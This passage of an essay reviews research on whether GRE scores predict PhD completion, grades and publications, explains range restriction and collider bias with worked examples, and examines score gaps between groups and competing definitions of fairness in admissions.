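In chemistry, the effect looks larger. Bridgeman and Cline studied 315 PhD students at a state flagship and an Ivy League university. In the bottom quarter of quantitative scores, 30% dropped out, compared with 14% in the top quarter. Even the bottom quarter scored above the national average. In electrical and computer engineering at the same universities, the dropout rates were 37% and 24%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Verbal and writing scores predicted nothing in either field. The researchers were ETS employees and studied only two universities, but they measured the right outcome, which is whether students left their PhD programs.

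*Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion* (Petersen, Erenrich and colleagues, 2018) looked at 1,805 US citizens and permanent residents who started PhDs in science, engineering or mathematics at four state flagship universities between 2000 and 2005. Among women, scores made no clear difference. Men with the lowest quantitative scores finished more often than those with the highest (74% of the bottom quarter, compared with 56% of the top quarter).

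The pattern for men appeared at all four universities, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the paper's data, men in the lowest quarter had scores between 200 and 660, with an average of 597, at about the 34th percentile. These scores don't support Bridgeman and Cline's objection that virtually no one in the sample had a low quantitative score.

A better objection is that the study pooled very different fields. If biologists have lower quantitative scores than mathematicians and finish more often, low scores will be associated with finishing even if scores make no difference within either field. The researchers found the same pattern within engineering, which weakens this objection, but they left all the other sciences pooled. Men with strong quantitative skills may also get better job offers before they finish. High scores could then be associated with leaving even if these men were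 capable of completing a PhD.

Petersen and colleagues also say the 2001 meta-analysis found negative or very weak correlations between GRE scores and completion in both the life sciences and the physical sciences. This is true of the life sciences, but in the physical sciences the correlations were 0.20 for verbal scores and 0.22 for quantitative scores, which are among the higher correlations with completion.

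These studies don't suggest that GRE scores predict how long a student will take to finish a PhD. Petersen and colleagues found no difference in time to degree between high and low scorers, and Moneta-Koehler and colleagues found none either. The meta-analysis had data on time to degree for only 160 students.

### The ETS study of 157,924 students

The largest single study, *The GRE as a predictor of persistence to a PhD* (Bridgeman, Olivera-Aguilar and Holtzman, 2023), covered 157,924 students in 1,672 programs. All had taken the GRE between 2012 and 2016, had said they wanted a doctorate, and had enrolled at a university within two years. The researchers used national enrollment records to see who was still enrolled four years after taking the test.

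In all seven groups of fields, students were more likely to be enrolled if they had higher verbal scores and less likely if they had higher quantitative scores. Writing scores had a significant positive effect in education, engineering and the physical sciences, and a negative one in the life sciences. Some of the differences were large. In the physical sciences, 40% of students in the lowest quarter of writing scores were still enrolled, compared with 78% in the highest quarter. For quantitative scores, the figures were 75% in the lowest quarter and 50% in the highest.

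But still being enrolled four years after the test is a poor measure of finishing a PhD. Someone who started two years after the test needed to last only two years to count as a success. The records also didn't include which degree a student was working toward, so a person who told ETS they wanted a doctorate but enrolled in a master's program and graduated on time counted as a dropout.

Most of the international students who "dropped out" in the ETS study had probably been in master's programs. In the physical sciences, the study's estimates imply that a US student with average scores had about an 81% chance of still being enrolled, compared with about 15% for an international student with the same scores. That gap would be astonishing if these were all PhD students. In the study by Miller and colleagues, citizenship made no significant difference to who finished a physics PhD, and the national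 figures they cite put completion at 68% for foreign women and 76% for foreign men, compared with 62% for Americans. Bridgeman and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that some of the students in the ETS study had really been seeking a master's degree.

International students in technical fields often have very high quantitative scores, while those who aren't native English speakers are at a disadvantage on the verbal and writing sections. The researchers didn't adjust for citizenship when they compared the highest and lowest quarters of scorers, so they were partly comparing American students with international students.

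The study's regression did adjust for this, and it implies much smaller effects. For a US student in the physical sciences with an average quantitative score, the predicted chance of still being enrolled rises from about 77% to 86% when both the verbal and writing scores go from the average of the lowest quarter to the average of the highest. In the unadjusted comparison, it was 31% for students in the lowest quarter on both and 81% for those in the highest quarter on both. When the quantitative score rises instead, the adjusted chance falls from about 83% to 78%.

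All three authors worked for ETS, which also paid for the study. That is a reason for caution, but they did publish a result that is awkward for ETS, because one of the test's main scores predicted in the wrong direction in every field. The conflict of interest may matter more for what they emphasized, such as the unadjusted gap between 40% and 78% that the abstract uses as its example.

The result also conflicts with the other ETS study, which found that chemistry students with higher quantitative scores were more likely to stay, while verbal and writing scores made no difference. The chemistry study covered only 315 students, compared with 157,924 in the larger study, but it measured departure from actual PhD programs, while the larger study's outcome measure is doubtful. The chemistry study is therefore probably better evidence about who finishes a PhD.

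### Publications

Evidence on whether GRE scores predict publications is limited, and most of it shows little or no effect. The observed correlations in the meta-analysis are 0.07 for verbal scores and 0.08 for quantitative scores, so each score explains less than 1% of the variance. Most of those data come from one 1966 study of applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships.

The correlations with citations are higher, up to 0.17 for the quantitative score. Citations partly reflect how useful other scientists found the work, so the GRE may predict the quality of research better than the quantity. But all the citation data come from the same 1966 study, and both the test and scientific publishing have changed a great deal since then.

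More recent evidence comes mostly from biomedicine. Moneta-Koehler and colleagues studied 271 Vanderbilt graduates and found no relationship between GRE scores and the number of first-author papers or conference presentations a student had, or whether the student won a fellowship. Petersen and colleagues cite a similar result for first-author papers at the University of North Carolina.

Sealy and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the 28 graduates who had been admitted without regard to scores, but their sample is too small to support it. They estimate that a quantitative score 20 percentile points higher was associated with 15% more publications, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% fewer to 39% more. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, that interval corresponds to anything from 18% fewer publications to nearly four times as many. The researchers write that their data can "rule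 out even mild relationships", which is clearly wrong for this outcome. These graduates did publish about as much as students admitted in the usual way, with a median of 5.5 papers compared with 5.

### When most results are not significant

The most recent large meta-analysis sounds much worse for the GRE than the one from 2001. *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,659 results from 201 studies. Feldon and colleagues report that 62.3% were not statistically significant, and they equate a non-significant result with scores having no predictive value.

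A study may find no significant correlation between GRE scores and an outcome because there is none, or because it had too few students to detect one. A nonsignificant result alone therefore doesn't show that the scores have no predictive value. The average sample for first-year grades in the 2001 meta-analysis had fewer than 40 students, so many of these studies would have missed a real but modest correlation.

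Feldon and colleagues found that GRE scores explained 3.24% of the variance across all outcomes, which is a correlation of 0.18. If that were the true correlation everywhere and every study had 85 students, about 62% of the results would fail to reach significance, the same share that Feldon and colleagues found. If GRE scores had no relationship with any outcome, about 95% would fail. Real studies differ in size and in what they measure, so the close match is partly luck. But we should expect a count like this when a test predicts weakly and many of the studies are small.

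The two meta-analyses found similar average effects, which are more informative than the count. Feldon and colleagues found that scores explained 4% of the variance in overall graduate grades and 2.56% in first-year grades. These are correlations of 0.20 and 0.16, compared with observed correlations between 0.21 and 0.24 in the 2001 meta-analysis. Neither analysis gives much support to the common claim that the GRE is best at predicting first-year grades.

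Feldon and colleagues also found that the GRE's predictive power had declined significantly over time. The test may have become less useful, perhaps because ETS has changed its content or graduate training has changed. But the studies have changed too. Recent researchers have paid more attention to completion and publications, which the GRE predicts less well than it predicts grades, and that shift alone would lower the average correlation. Journals may also have become more willing to publish null results as interest in dropping the test grew. If programs became more selective, the students in recent studies would have more similar scores, which would also weaken the correlations.

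Grade inflation could also explain the decline, since grades carry less information when nearly everyone gets an A. Kuncel and colleagues looked for signs of it in studies up to 1999 and found that the correlation between GRE scores and first-year grades was no lower in later studies than in earlier ones. If grade inflation explains the decline, its effect must have come after those studies.

### Is "does not predict" a fair summary?

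It's fair to say that GRE scores don't predict whether students finish a biomedical PhD. In the best evidence, the effect is close to zero, and the estimate is precise enough to make a large effect unlikely among the kind of students these programs admit. It's almost fair to say the same about publications, although those data are either old or from a few biomedical programs.

GRE scores do predict PhD students' grades. Among enrolled students, the correlation is around 0.2, perhaps a little higher, and critics of the test have found it in their own studies. Scores have a similar correlation with faculty ratings, but this seems to reflect coursework and writing more than research. In physics and chemistry, scores are weakly related to completion, so saying they do not predict it is an overstatement.

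Miller and colleagues are more careful in their abstract than in their title. In the abstract, they write that the usual admissions measures don't predict completion as well as committees presume. They can reasonably conclude this from their data, and it is enough to argue against a strict cut-off. The Rochester Institute of Technology, where several of them work, announced the study as *GRE fails to identify successful Ph.D. students*, which leaves out the comparison with what committees had believed.

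It's hard to say whether GRE scores predict how PhD students do in the humanities. The 2001 meta-analysis had completion data for just 61 humanities students, and the ETS study adds only its doubtful enrollment measure.

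## Can a useful test look useless among the people it selected?

A test can predict performance well among everyone who applies and still have almost no correlation with it among those who get in. The studies of who finishes a PhD and who publishes followed only admitted students, whom committees had usually chosen partly for their GRE scores, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

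One reason a useful test can look useless is *range restriction*. Admitted students tend to have similar scores, so differences in score can't account for much of the difference in how well they do. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) gives the example of age and running speed. Toddlers and people in their eighties run more slowly than 20-year-olds, but a study of college students alone would find hardly any link between age and speed. Comparisons limited to the leading AI models have the same problem.

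The other reason is *collider bias*, a false or distorted association that appears when researchers study only cases selected for an outcome that has several causes. Here the outcome is admission, and its causes include test scores and research experience. A student admitted despite a low score probably had some other strength, which makes the low score look harmless.

### A worked example

Suppose each applicant has a test score, x, and other merit, y. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are unrelated among applicants. Performance in the program is x + y plus luck, which has a variance of 2. The variance of performance is then 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The test explains a quarter of that variance, so its correlation with performance is 0.50.

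The committee can see both x and y. It gives them equal weight, which is the right choice here, and admits the applicants with the highest totals.

| Group | Correlation of test with performance | Correlation of test with other merit |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.50 | 0 |
| Admitted, if the committee takes the top half | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| Admitted, if the committee takes the top tenth | 0.14 | −0.71 |

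With the test, the admitted class performs about 2.5 points above the average applicant. If the committee could see only y, the class would perform about 1.8 points above, a difference of more than a third of a standard deviation of performance. But a researcher who studied only the top tenth would find that the test explained 2% of the variance, and might wrongly advise the program to drop it.

In the top-half case, applicants get in if x + y is above 0. Someone with a test score of −1 therefore needs other merit above 1, and the applicants who have it average about 1.5 on other merit. Someone with a test score of 1 only needs other merit above −1, and those applicants average about 0.3. Expected performance is therefore about 0.5 for the admitted low scorer and about 1.3 for the admitted high scorer, a gap of 0.8 points. Among all applicants with the same two test scores, the gap would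 be 2 points.

In the top-half case, the narrower range of scores causes only about a third of the fall in correlation. The standard deviation of scores drops from 1 to 0.83, which alone would lower the correlation from 0.50 to 0.43. The rest of the fall, to 0.27, happens because the committee also selected on y.

In reality, x and y are probably related, since applicants with high scores may also have more research experience. Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, gives a formula for how selection changes the correlation between them. Taking the top half makes the correlation negative unless it was above 0.47 among applicants, which he considers higher than expected for traits as different as test scores and research experience. A correlation of 0.3 among applicants would become about −0.19 among those admitted.

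### How the committee's rule changes the result

Small, also a physicist, simulated 100,000 students with two traits, which he called GRE score and research experience. Each trait explained a quarter of the variance in performance, and luck explained the other half. Having a lot of one trait was little help to a student who lacked the other. He then applied different admission rules, each admitting 23% of the students, roughly matching the 2009 ratio of Americans starting physics PhDs to Americans earning physics bachelor's degrees.

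| Who gets in | GRE and performance | Experience and performance | GRE and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Best predicted performance | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.53 |
| Above the same cut-off on both traits | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Highest sum of the two traits | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.62 |
| Highest sum, with the GRE counted twice | 0.03 | 0.43 | −0.54 |

In the last row, the committee gives the GRE too much weight and admits people with high scores and little experience, many of whom do badly. The GRE then seems worthless and experience seems very important, although both matter equally. So a correlation near zero could mean that the test is useless, or that the committee relied on it too heavily. Either way, the committee should rely on it less, but it should drop the test only if the test is useless.

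Small also divided each admitted class into two tiers, as if the stronger students had gone to more competitive programs. In the lower tier, with the GRE counted twice, the correlation between GRE scores and performance was −0.30. This could help explain why men with low quantitative scores finished more often than men with high ones at the four state universities Petersen and colleagues studied. Those programs may have given the scores too much weight, though there is no direct evidence of this.

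In another simulation, Small admitted everyone and then looked only at the most successful. Among the top 1% of performers, the correlation between GRE scores and performance was 0.20. So some very successful people will have low scores even if the test predicts well. This weakens the argument against the Physics GRE that cites astronomers who won prize fellowships despite low scores.

These simulations show what could happen if the test were a good predictor, but they can't show that it is one. Small took his starting correlation of 0.50 from a meta-analysis of subject tests and faculty ratings. Kuncel and colleagues estimated a correlation of only about 0.2 between GRE scores and finishing a degree, even after correcting it upward. Small also assumed that everyone above the line enrolls, and he notes that real classes are probably more varied, which would make the distortion smaller.

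### Correcting for the missing applicants

Researchers often try to undo range restriction with a formula:

corrected correlation = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among admitted students, and u is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of admitted students' scores. If both groups have the same spread, u is 1 and the correlation doesn't change.

In the top-half example, r is 0.27 and u is 1/0.83, or 1.21. The formula gives 0.32, well short of the true 0.50. For the top tenth, it gives 0.19.

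The formula falls short because the committee didn't select on the test alone. If it had taken the top half on x and ignored y, r would have been 0.33 and u 1.66, and the formula would have returned exactly 0.50. The formula works when an extra point of score predicts as large a gain in the outcome among admitted students as among applicants. When the committee also selects on y, an extra point predicts only about half as large a gain among admitted students, because those with higher scores tend to be weaker in everything else.

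A correction can also be too large if researchers compare students with too broad a group. Bridgeman and Cline's engineering students had a standard deviation of about 4 points on the quantitative section, compared with 9.5 for all test takers. But engineers who apply to PhD programs have more similar scores than test takers in general, so using 9.5 would overcorrect. Kuncel and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing students with people who planned to study the same field. For quantitative scores they found an average u of about 1.37, which raises a correlation of 0.24 to 0.32 before adjusting for noisy outcomes. This correction could still be too large for a program whose applicants have more similar scores than everyone planning to study the field.

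Psychologists who study hiring have used similar corrections for decades. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that hiring methods predict job performance considerably less well than researchers had thought. The usual mistake was to measure u in the few studies where employers had used the test to hire people, and then apply that value to every study. Most studies tested current employees, who had probably been hired on some other basis, such as an interview. Unless interview ratings and test scores are very closely correlated, choosing people by interview barely narrows the range of their test scores.

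In a European meta-analysis of 120 studies of cognitive ability tests, corrections for range restriction and noisy job ratings raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees. When Sackett and colleagues re-examined such estimates for many hiring methods, most of the average correlations fell by 0.10 to 0.20.

This criticism applies less to the GRE, because committees did use the scores, and Kuncel and colleagues had values of u for about two-thirds of their samples. But Sackett also warns against working out u from the acceptance rate, and that warning does apply, because *How selective are psychology graduate programs?* (1999) explains low GRE correlations in psychology partly by low acceptance rates. Sackett and colleagues point to 174 colleges that made offers to 62% of applicants on average. If these colleges had chosen on the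 SAT alone, u would have been 1.54, but it was actually 1.2.

Schonemann and Heene (2009) complain in *Predictive validities* that ETS researchers corrected correlations upward more readily than downward. In a 2005 report, a correction for range restriction raised one GRE correlation from 0.25 to 0.50, but the researchers didn't adjust for a bias in small samples that makes correlations too high. Schonemann and Heene simulated departments of 25 students in which two test scores were unrelated to grades. Fitting the best combination of the two scores separately in each department still produced an average correlation of 0.27.

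They also argue that a test that predicts poorly among enrolled students will probably predict poorly among applicants. The worked example shows why this doesn't follow. But they make a good point about small samples, where even an uncorrected correlation can be too high when researchers combine several scores.

### The dispute over the physics study

The 2019 physics study by Miller and colleagues found at most weak links between test scores and PhD completion. Weissman argued that their model hid much of the tests' predictive power. The dispute over the study involved both collider bias and overlapping predictors.

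His first objection was *collinearity*, which means that two predictors are so closely related that it's hard to separate their effects. The model included both Quantitative and Physics GRE scores, which had a correlation of 0.55. Weissman compares this to predicting people's height from the sizes of their left and right shoes. Neither size may look significant while the other is in the model, but dropping both would make the prediction much worse.

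He therefore combined the two scores with equal weight. A model that overestimates the effect of one score will usually underestimate the effect of the other, so the combined effect is more certain than either alone. This gave his figure of about 4.5 standard errors for all students. The figure was 3.4 for US students and only 1.5 for US women, a much smaller group. Among US students, going from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the combined score roughly doubled the odds of finishing, about the difference between completion rates of 60% and 75%.

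This is good evidence that the two tests together predicted completion in physics. It is weaker evidence about the GRE alone, though Weissman thinks the quantitative score would produce most of the effect by itself.

His other objection was that the model adjusted for program rank, which amounts to comparing students within the same tier. A student with low scores in a top program probably had excellent letters or research experience, so the comparison adds to the collider bias that admission had already caused. Adjusting for rank is right if top programs simply make it easier to finish, but if more of their students finish because these programs pick people with strengths the model leaves out, the adjustment makes scores look less useful than they are.

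Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020) defended adjusting for program rank in *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access”*. They argued that top programs select, fund and mentor students differently, and that ignoring this could exaggerate the effect of scores. They also fitted a model that left out rank but allowed for differences between individual programs. In that model, the Physics GRE effect was almost the same as before and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

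This doesn't answer Weissman's objection. The new model measured each student's score against the average for their own program, an even narrower comparison than one within a tier. It also left out the quantitative score, the stronger of the two predictors. The group's 2021 follow-up, *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA*, is better evidence for Miller's side because it left out program rank and found similar effects. Adjusting for rank may therefore have had little effect on the results, although the data still included only admitted students.

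Miller and colleagues replied that the collinearity was well below the level that usually worries statisticians. By their figures, overlap with the other variables made the standard error about 25% larger for the quantitative score and 42% larger for the Physics GRE. These increases are moderate, but they matter when an effect is close to the threshold for significance. They also acknowledged that allowing for correlated errors would make the uncertainty ranges in their original graph about three times narrower.

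Their own comparison of models suggests the scores helped. They used a measure of model quality that penalizes extra variables, and treated a difference of six or more as substantial. For all students, the model with test scores and college grades beat the one with grades alone by 7.6. For US students the advantage was 2.3, and for US men there was none. For US women, the model with grades alone did better by 4.5.

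The researchers acknowledged range restriction in the quantitative scores but considered it minor, estimating that the spread in their sample was about two-thirds of that among all GRE takers planning to study physics. Their listed percentiles suggest that the problem was more serious. The middle half of their students spanned 10 percentile points on the quantitative section, compared with 22 for all those planning to study physics. On the Physics GRE, the difference was much smaller, with spans of 43 points for their students and 49 for test takers overall.

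Miller and colleagues said they weren't trying to validate the GRE for everyone who takes it. That is reasonable, but a department thinking of dropping the test needs to know how applicants it would previously have turned away would do in its program. Weissman proposed randomly assigning volunteer departments to use the GRE or ignore it, and following their students. Miller and colleagues thought the time and money would be better spent on mentoring and on making departments more welcoming.

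### A program that ignored the scores

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from programs that collected scores but didn't select on them. Huitema and Stein (1993), in *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range*, studied one such psychology program. The spread of GRE scores was almost identical among its 204 applicants and the 138 who enrolled. Among the enrolled students, total GRE scores correlated with performance at 0.55 to 0.70, far higher than most studies find.

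These correlations are higher than even the corrected correlations with grades in the 2001 meta-analysis, so range restriction probably isn't the whole explanation. According to Weissman, the outcomes were results in statistics, assessment and research methods classes, which may be unusually close to what the GRE tests. The data also came from a single department.

In the small Vanderbilt program that ignored GRE scores, the scores showed no clear link with publications. The two studies don't really conflict, because publications are a very different outcome from classwork.

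### What the test adds to an application

Null results among admitted students are therefore weak evidence that a test is useless for choosing among applicants. They aren't evidence that it is useful either, but we can still learn something from them about the kind of students programs admit.

A narrow range of scores also can't explain every null result by itself. In Vanderbilt's main biomedical program, students with higher quantitative scores got better first-semester grades but were no more likely to finish, even though the range of scores was restricted in both cases. Collider bias might explain some of the difference. If low scorers got in because they were persistent or good at research, and these strengths matter more for finishing than for coursework, the test would look worse as a predictor of finishing.

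Even a test that predicts well among all applicants may add little to the rest of an application. The worked example favored the test because the score was unrelated to everything else the committee knew. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) studied 13,092 applications to a public policy master's program. They predicted grades in the required first-semester economics and statistics courses, using estimated grades for applicants who never enrolled.

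A model based on college grades and the strength of the applicant's college explained 18% of the variance among all applicants. Adding GRE scores raised this to 35%. But when the researchers simulated admitting the top 20% by predicted grade, the class averaged 3.63 with GRE scores and 3.58 without them. Once they added details from transcripts, letters, résumés and essays to both models, the gap shrank to 0.03 grade points.

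The gain was small because nearly 90% of applicants got the same decision either way. The others were mostly near the admission cutoff, and those who gained a place were similar to those who lost one.

Most students in these courses got a B+ or an A−, so a difference of 0.05 is more meaningful than it sounds. But the result comes from one master's program and depends on how well Gaebler and colleagues estimated grades for people who never enrolled. The gain could be even smaller for a PhD program focused mainly on research.

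## What part did score gaps between groups play, and do AI benchmarks have similar gaps?

Average GRE scores differ by sex, race and citizenship, and a strict cut-off turns these gaps into much larger differences in who gets considered. This gave departments a reason to drop the test even if it helped predict how students would do. The limited evidence doesn't suggest that GRE scores seriously underestimate how well women or Black students will do. But a test that predicts weakly can still exclude many people who would have succeeded, and more from some groups than others.

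AI benchmarks can hide similar gaps, but these are between the people a model serves.

### The gaps in average scores

These are the averages that ETS reports for 2023–24.

| Group | Test takers | Verbal | Quantitative | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US men | 32,687 | 154.4 | 154.1 | 3.9 |
| US women | 52,148 | 150.9 | 148.9 | 3.8 |
| Non-US men | 96,867 | 150.8 | 161.5 | 3.3 |
| Non-US women | 73,126 | 150.3 | 160.1 | 3.3 |
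| Asian Americans | 9,030 | 153.6 | 155.0 | 4.1 |
| White Americans | 41,224 | 152.9 | 151.1 | 3.9 |
| Mexican Americans | 3,317 | 148.6 | 146.8 | 3.6 |
| Black Americans | 6,872 | 147.8 | 144.9 | 3.4 |

American men scored 5.2 points higher on average than American women on the GRE's quantitative section, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Among foreign test takers, the gap was 1.4 points. Part of the American gap may come from who decides to take the test. Women were 61% of American test takers but 43% of foreign ones, and they may have been applying to different fields.

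The gap between white and Black Americans on the GRE's quantitative section was 6.2 points, or 0.8 standard deviations. *Bias, Fairness, and Validity in Graduate Admissions* (Woo, LeBreton and colleagues, 2020) reports a gap of 1.03 standard deviations in ETS data from 2012. The gap may have narrowed since 2012, but far fewer Americans now take the test, so current test takers may not be comparable to earlier ones. ETS says such gaps can reflect differences in courses, interests and skills, as well as unequal educational opportunities.

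### How a cut-off widens a gap

Suppose a department considers only applicants above a minimum quantitative score. These are the shares of American test takers in each group who would pass, assuming each group's scores follow a bell curve with the average and spread that ETS reports.

| Group | Cut-off of 150 | Cut-off of 155 | Cut-off of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56% | 31% | 12% |
| Black | 25% | 9% | 2.5% |
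| Men | 68% | 46% | 25% |
| Women | 44% | 22% | 8% |

White test takers are about twice as likely as Black test takers to pass the lowest cut-off, and five times as likely to pass the highest. The groups' average scores are the same in both cases, but a modest difference between those averages has a larger proportional effect on pass rates at a high cut-off, because few people in either group score that high.

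ETS's *A Balanced Approach to GRE Score Use* (2016) gives a similar example with real scores. It uses a minimum combined verbal and quantitative score of 300, which is close to the average total. Among people who took the test in 2011–12, 78% of Black test takers scored below 300, compared with 36% of white and 34% of Asian American test takers. The minimum would also have excluded 49% of women and 34% of men. ETS also warns that a combined minimum can exclude someone who is strong in the skill a program needs and weak in the other.

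A cut-off can also favor foreign test takers. By the same bell-curve estimate, a minimum quantitative score of 160 would pass about 54% of them and 14% of Americans. Few people would take this as evidence that the GRE is biased against Americans, since many of the foreign test takers are applying to technical programs.

In physics, a cut-off may also favor applicants from certain colleges. Mikkelsen and colleagues studied Physics GRE scores in 2,575 applications from US students to five universities. In some cases, an applicant's college mattered about as much as their sex or college grades to their chance of passing a cut-off.

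### Who pays for the test, and who applies

The GRE's cost can also affect who applies. A student who applies to ten programs would now pay $489 for the test and score reports, if the first four reports are still free, as they were in 2020. ETS offers fee reductions, but many students don't know about them.

McEldowney, Townsend and colleagues surveyed mathematics students at American colleges in 2022–23 for *Undergraduate Gender Differences in Knowledge of the GRE*. Only 23% of those who had heard of the GRE knew that fee waivers existed. Women rated the cost of the test at 3.1 on average, and everyone else at 2.6, on a scale from 1 (not a barrier) to 5 (a very significant barrier). They gave almost the same ratings to the need to do well on the test. The survey didn't track who went on to apply, so it can't show how many students the test deterred from applying.

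The physics subject test could cost applicants much more than its fee. In *Physics GRE Requirements Create Uneven Playing Field for Graduate Applicants* (Owens, Zwickl and colleagues, 2020), 69 graduate students in physics and astronomy described how they had chosen where to apply. Some had traveled up to 300 miles to a test center and paid for a hotel. A third had never taken the test, most often because they couldn't afford it, and many in this group had applied to only two or three programs. ETS has since begun to offer the subject tests remotely, which should reduce the need to travel.

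Making the test optional didn't remove the pressure to take it. Nineteen of the students had taken the Physics GRE and applied to a program where it was optional. All ten women sent their scores, though nine considered them low, while only four of the nine men sent theirs. One woman explained, "I didn't want them to think that I had something to hide." The numbers are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Owens and colleagues recommend that programs tell applicants not to send scores at all.

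Everyone in that study had got into graduate school, so it missed anyone who gave up on applying. Mikkelsen and colleagues cite a survey of students from underrepresented groups who had been interested in a physics PhD but didn't apply. The GRE was the barrier these students mentioned most often.

### Different scores, wrong predictions and unfair use

Arguments about the GRE often mix up three claims. The first, that groups have different average scores, is true. The second, called predictive bias, is that the test systematically overpredicts or underpredicts how well some groups will perform. The third is that using the test is unfair. Whether that is true depends partly on what people mean by fairness.

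A gap in averages doesn't prove predictive bias. *Reducing Bias in the Admissions Process* (Bridgeman, 2019) gives the example that men are taller than women on average, which doesn't make tape measures biased. This is correct, but we can check a tape measure against another ruler. There is no second, trusted measure of readiness for a PhD, so researchers have to check the GRE against how students do later.

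To test for bias, researchers fit one equation that predicts all students' graduate grades, then compare each group's actual grades with the predictions. If a group does better than predicted, the equation underpredicts for that group, and a committee that relies on it will admit too few of the group's applicants. If a group does worse, the equation overpredicts, which gives the group's applicants an advantage.

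Burton and Wang (2005), in *Predicting Long-Term Success in Graduate School*, compared the graduate grades of about 1,300 students in 19 departments with the grades predicted from their GRE scores and college grades together. Women's grades were 0.01 points higher than predicted, and men's were 0.02 points lower. Women most exceeded their predicted grades in chemistry, by an average of 0.06 points. In education, the only field with many Black students, Black students' grades were 0.06 points lower than predicted.

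These differences are too small to matter much in admissions. But Burton and Wang worked for ETS, their sample had very few minority students in fields other than education, and they ran no significance tests. Their equation also included college grades, so it doesn't show whether GRE scores alone would mispredict.

Woo and colleagues found no large study of predictive bias in the GRE. For the SAT, they report a general consensus that it overpredicts college grades for Black students compared with white students, and underpredicts them for women compared with men. The GRE may do the same, but this needs testing.

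Measurement error is one of several possible causes of overprediction. If two people from different groups both score 155, the one from the lower-scoring group is somewhat more likely to have scored above their usual level, because fewer people in that group usually score that high. Given the GRE's standard error of 2.6 points and the score gap between white and Black Americans, this effect would be about 0.7 points.

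The grades could also be at fault. If professors grade some students more harshly or give them less help, those students will get lower grades than predicted even if the test measured their preparation correctly. Comparing scores with grades can't distinguish this from a fault in the test.

Individual questions can be biased too. ETS compares people from different groups who have similar overall ability and looks for questions on which one group does unexpectedly badly. It leaves out questions with large differences unless they are essential to the content. Because this method uses performance on the test to decide who has similar ability, it would miss anything that lowered a group's results on every question by about the same amount.

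Woo and colleagues report some evidence that Black test takers were less likely than white test takers to get easy questions right but more likely to get difficult ones right. When ETS piloted new types of question, it eliminated those that tended to produce group differences. ETS's researchers say that gaps aren't proof of bias, but eliminating a type of question still makes sense if another type measures the same skill equally well with a smaller gap.

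### The critics' case

In 2014, the physicists Casey Miller and Keivan Stassun argued that minimum GRE scores hurt women and minority applicants, as Mikkelsen and colleagues summarize. In the physical sciences, women scored 80 points lower than men on average, and Black test takers scored 200 points lower than white test takers, on the GRE's old scale. Evidence that the test predicts equally well for every group doesn't rebut this argument, which depends only on the score gaps and the use of a minimum score.

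Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the groups' quantitative scores have the same averages and spread as those of white and Black Americans, respectively. Within each group, scores correlate at 0.3 with later performance, and one equation predicts performance equally well for both, so there is no predictive bias. Half of the first group would succeed if admitted. The department admits everyone who scores at least 155.

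| | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would succeed if admitted | 500 | 405 |
| Admitted | 306 | 95 |
| Admitted and succeed | 196 | 59 |

Admitted students succeed at about the same rate in both groups, 64% and 62%, so by that standard the department treats the groups alike. But among people who would have succeeded, it admits 39% of the first group and only 15% of the second.

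This happens because the test predicts performance only weakly. The groups differ by 0.8 standard deviations in scores but by only about 0.24 in expected performance, so the cut-off greatly exaggerates the difference between them. If scores predicted performance perfectly, the department would admit the strongest performers from both groups.

Woo and colleagues list several definitions of fairness that conflict in this way. By one definition, this department is fair because its predictions are equally accurate on average for each group. By another, it is unfair because the chance of admission for people who would succeed depends on their group. We can't decide which definition to use by collecting more data on the GRE.

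Some critics also argue that the test works less well for minority students. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Feldon and colleagues found that GRE scores predicted grades less well in samples with a higher proportion of people of color, but this pattern was not statistically significant. Among results where students with lower scores did better, scores explained 0.16% of the variance in all-white samples and 7.3% in samples made up entirely of people of color.

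Small samples could produce the result of that second comparison. Even if scores had no relationship with outcomes, the negative correlations found in groups of 15 students would explain about 7% of the variance on average. If the samples without white students were mostly small, much of the trend could be chance.

### What committees use instead

Woo and colleagues reply that critics hold the GRE to a standard they don't apply to the rest of an application. Researchers can look for bias in the test because everyone who takes it gets a score. Many programs never score letters or personal statements, so nobody can measure bias in how those programs judge them.

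Letters of recommendation add a little to GRE scores and college grades in predicting who finishes a PhD. But professors often disagree about the same applicant, and what they write may depend on the applicant's sex. In research on letters for a faculty job, letters about women had more hints of doubt, such as weak praise, and some of these hints were associated with less favorable hiring decisions.

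The prestige of an applicant's college also carries earlier inequalities into graduate admissions. In 2016, Black people made up 14.6% of Americans aged 18 to 24 but, on average, 5.1% of enrollment at the 25 top-ranked American universities. For Hispanic people, the figures were 21.7% and 8.5%. A committee that gives more weight to prestige after dropping the GRE could therefore favor many of the same people the GRE favored.

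Research experience seems more relevant to a PhD, but students who need a paid job may not have time for it. Woo and colleagues found little research on whether it predicts success in graduate school. Researchers have studied personal statements more and found that they predict graduate grades poorly, with a correlation of 0.13. Applicants can also pay someone to help write them.

This is a good argument against assuming that an application without the GRE is fair, but a weaker one for keeping the test. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence on letters and interviews comes from hiring, and they don't show that these would produce gaps as large as a GRE cut-off does. A committee could also drop the test and score the other materials more consistently. They recommend more consistent scoring in any case.

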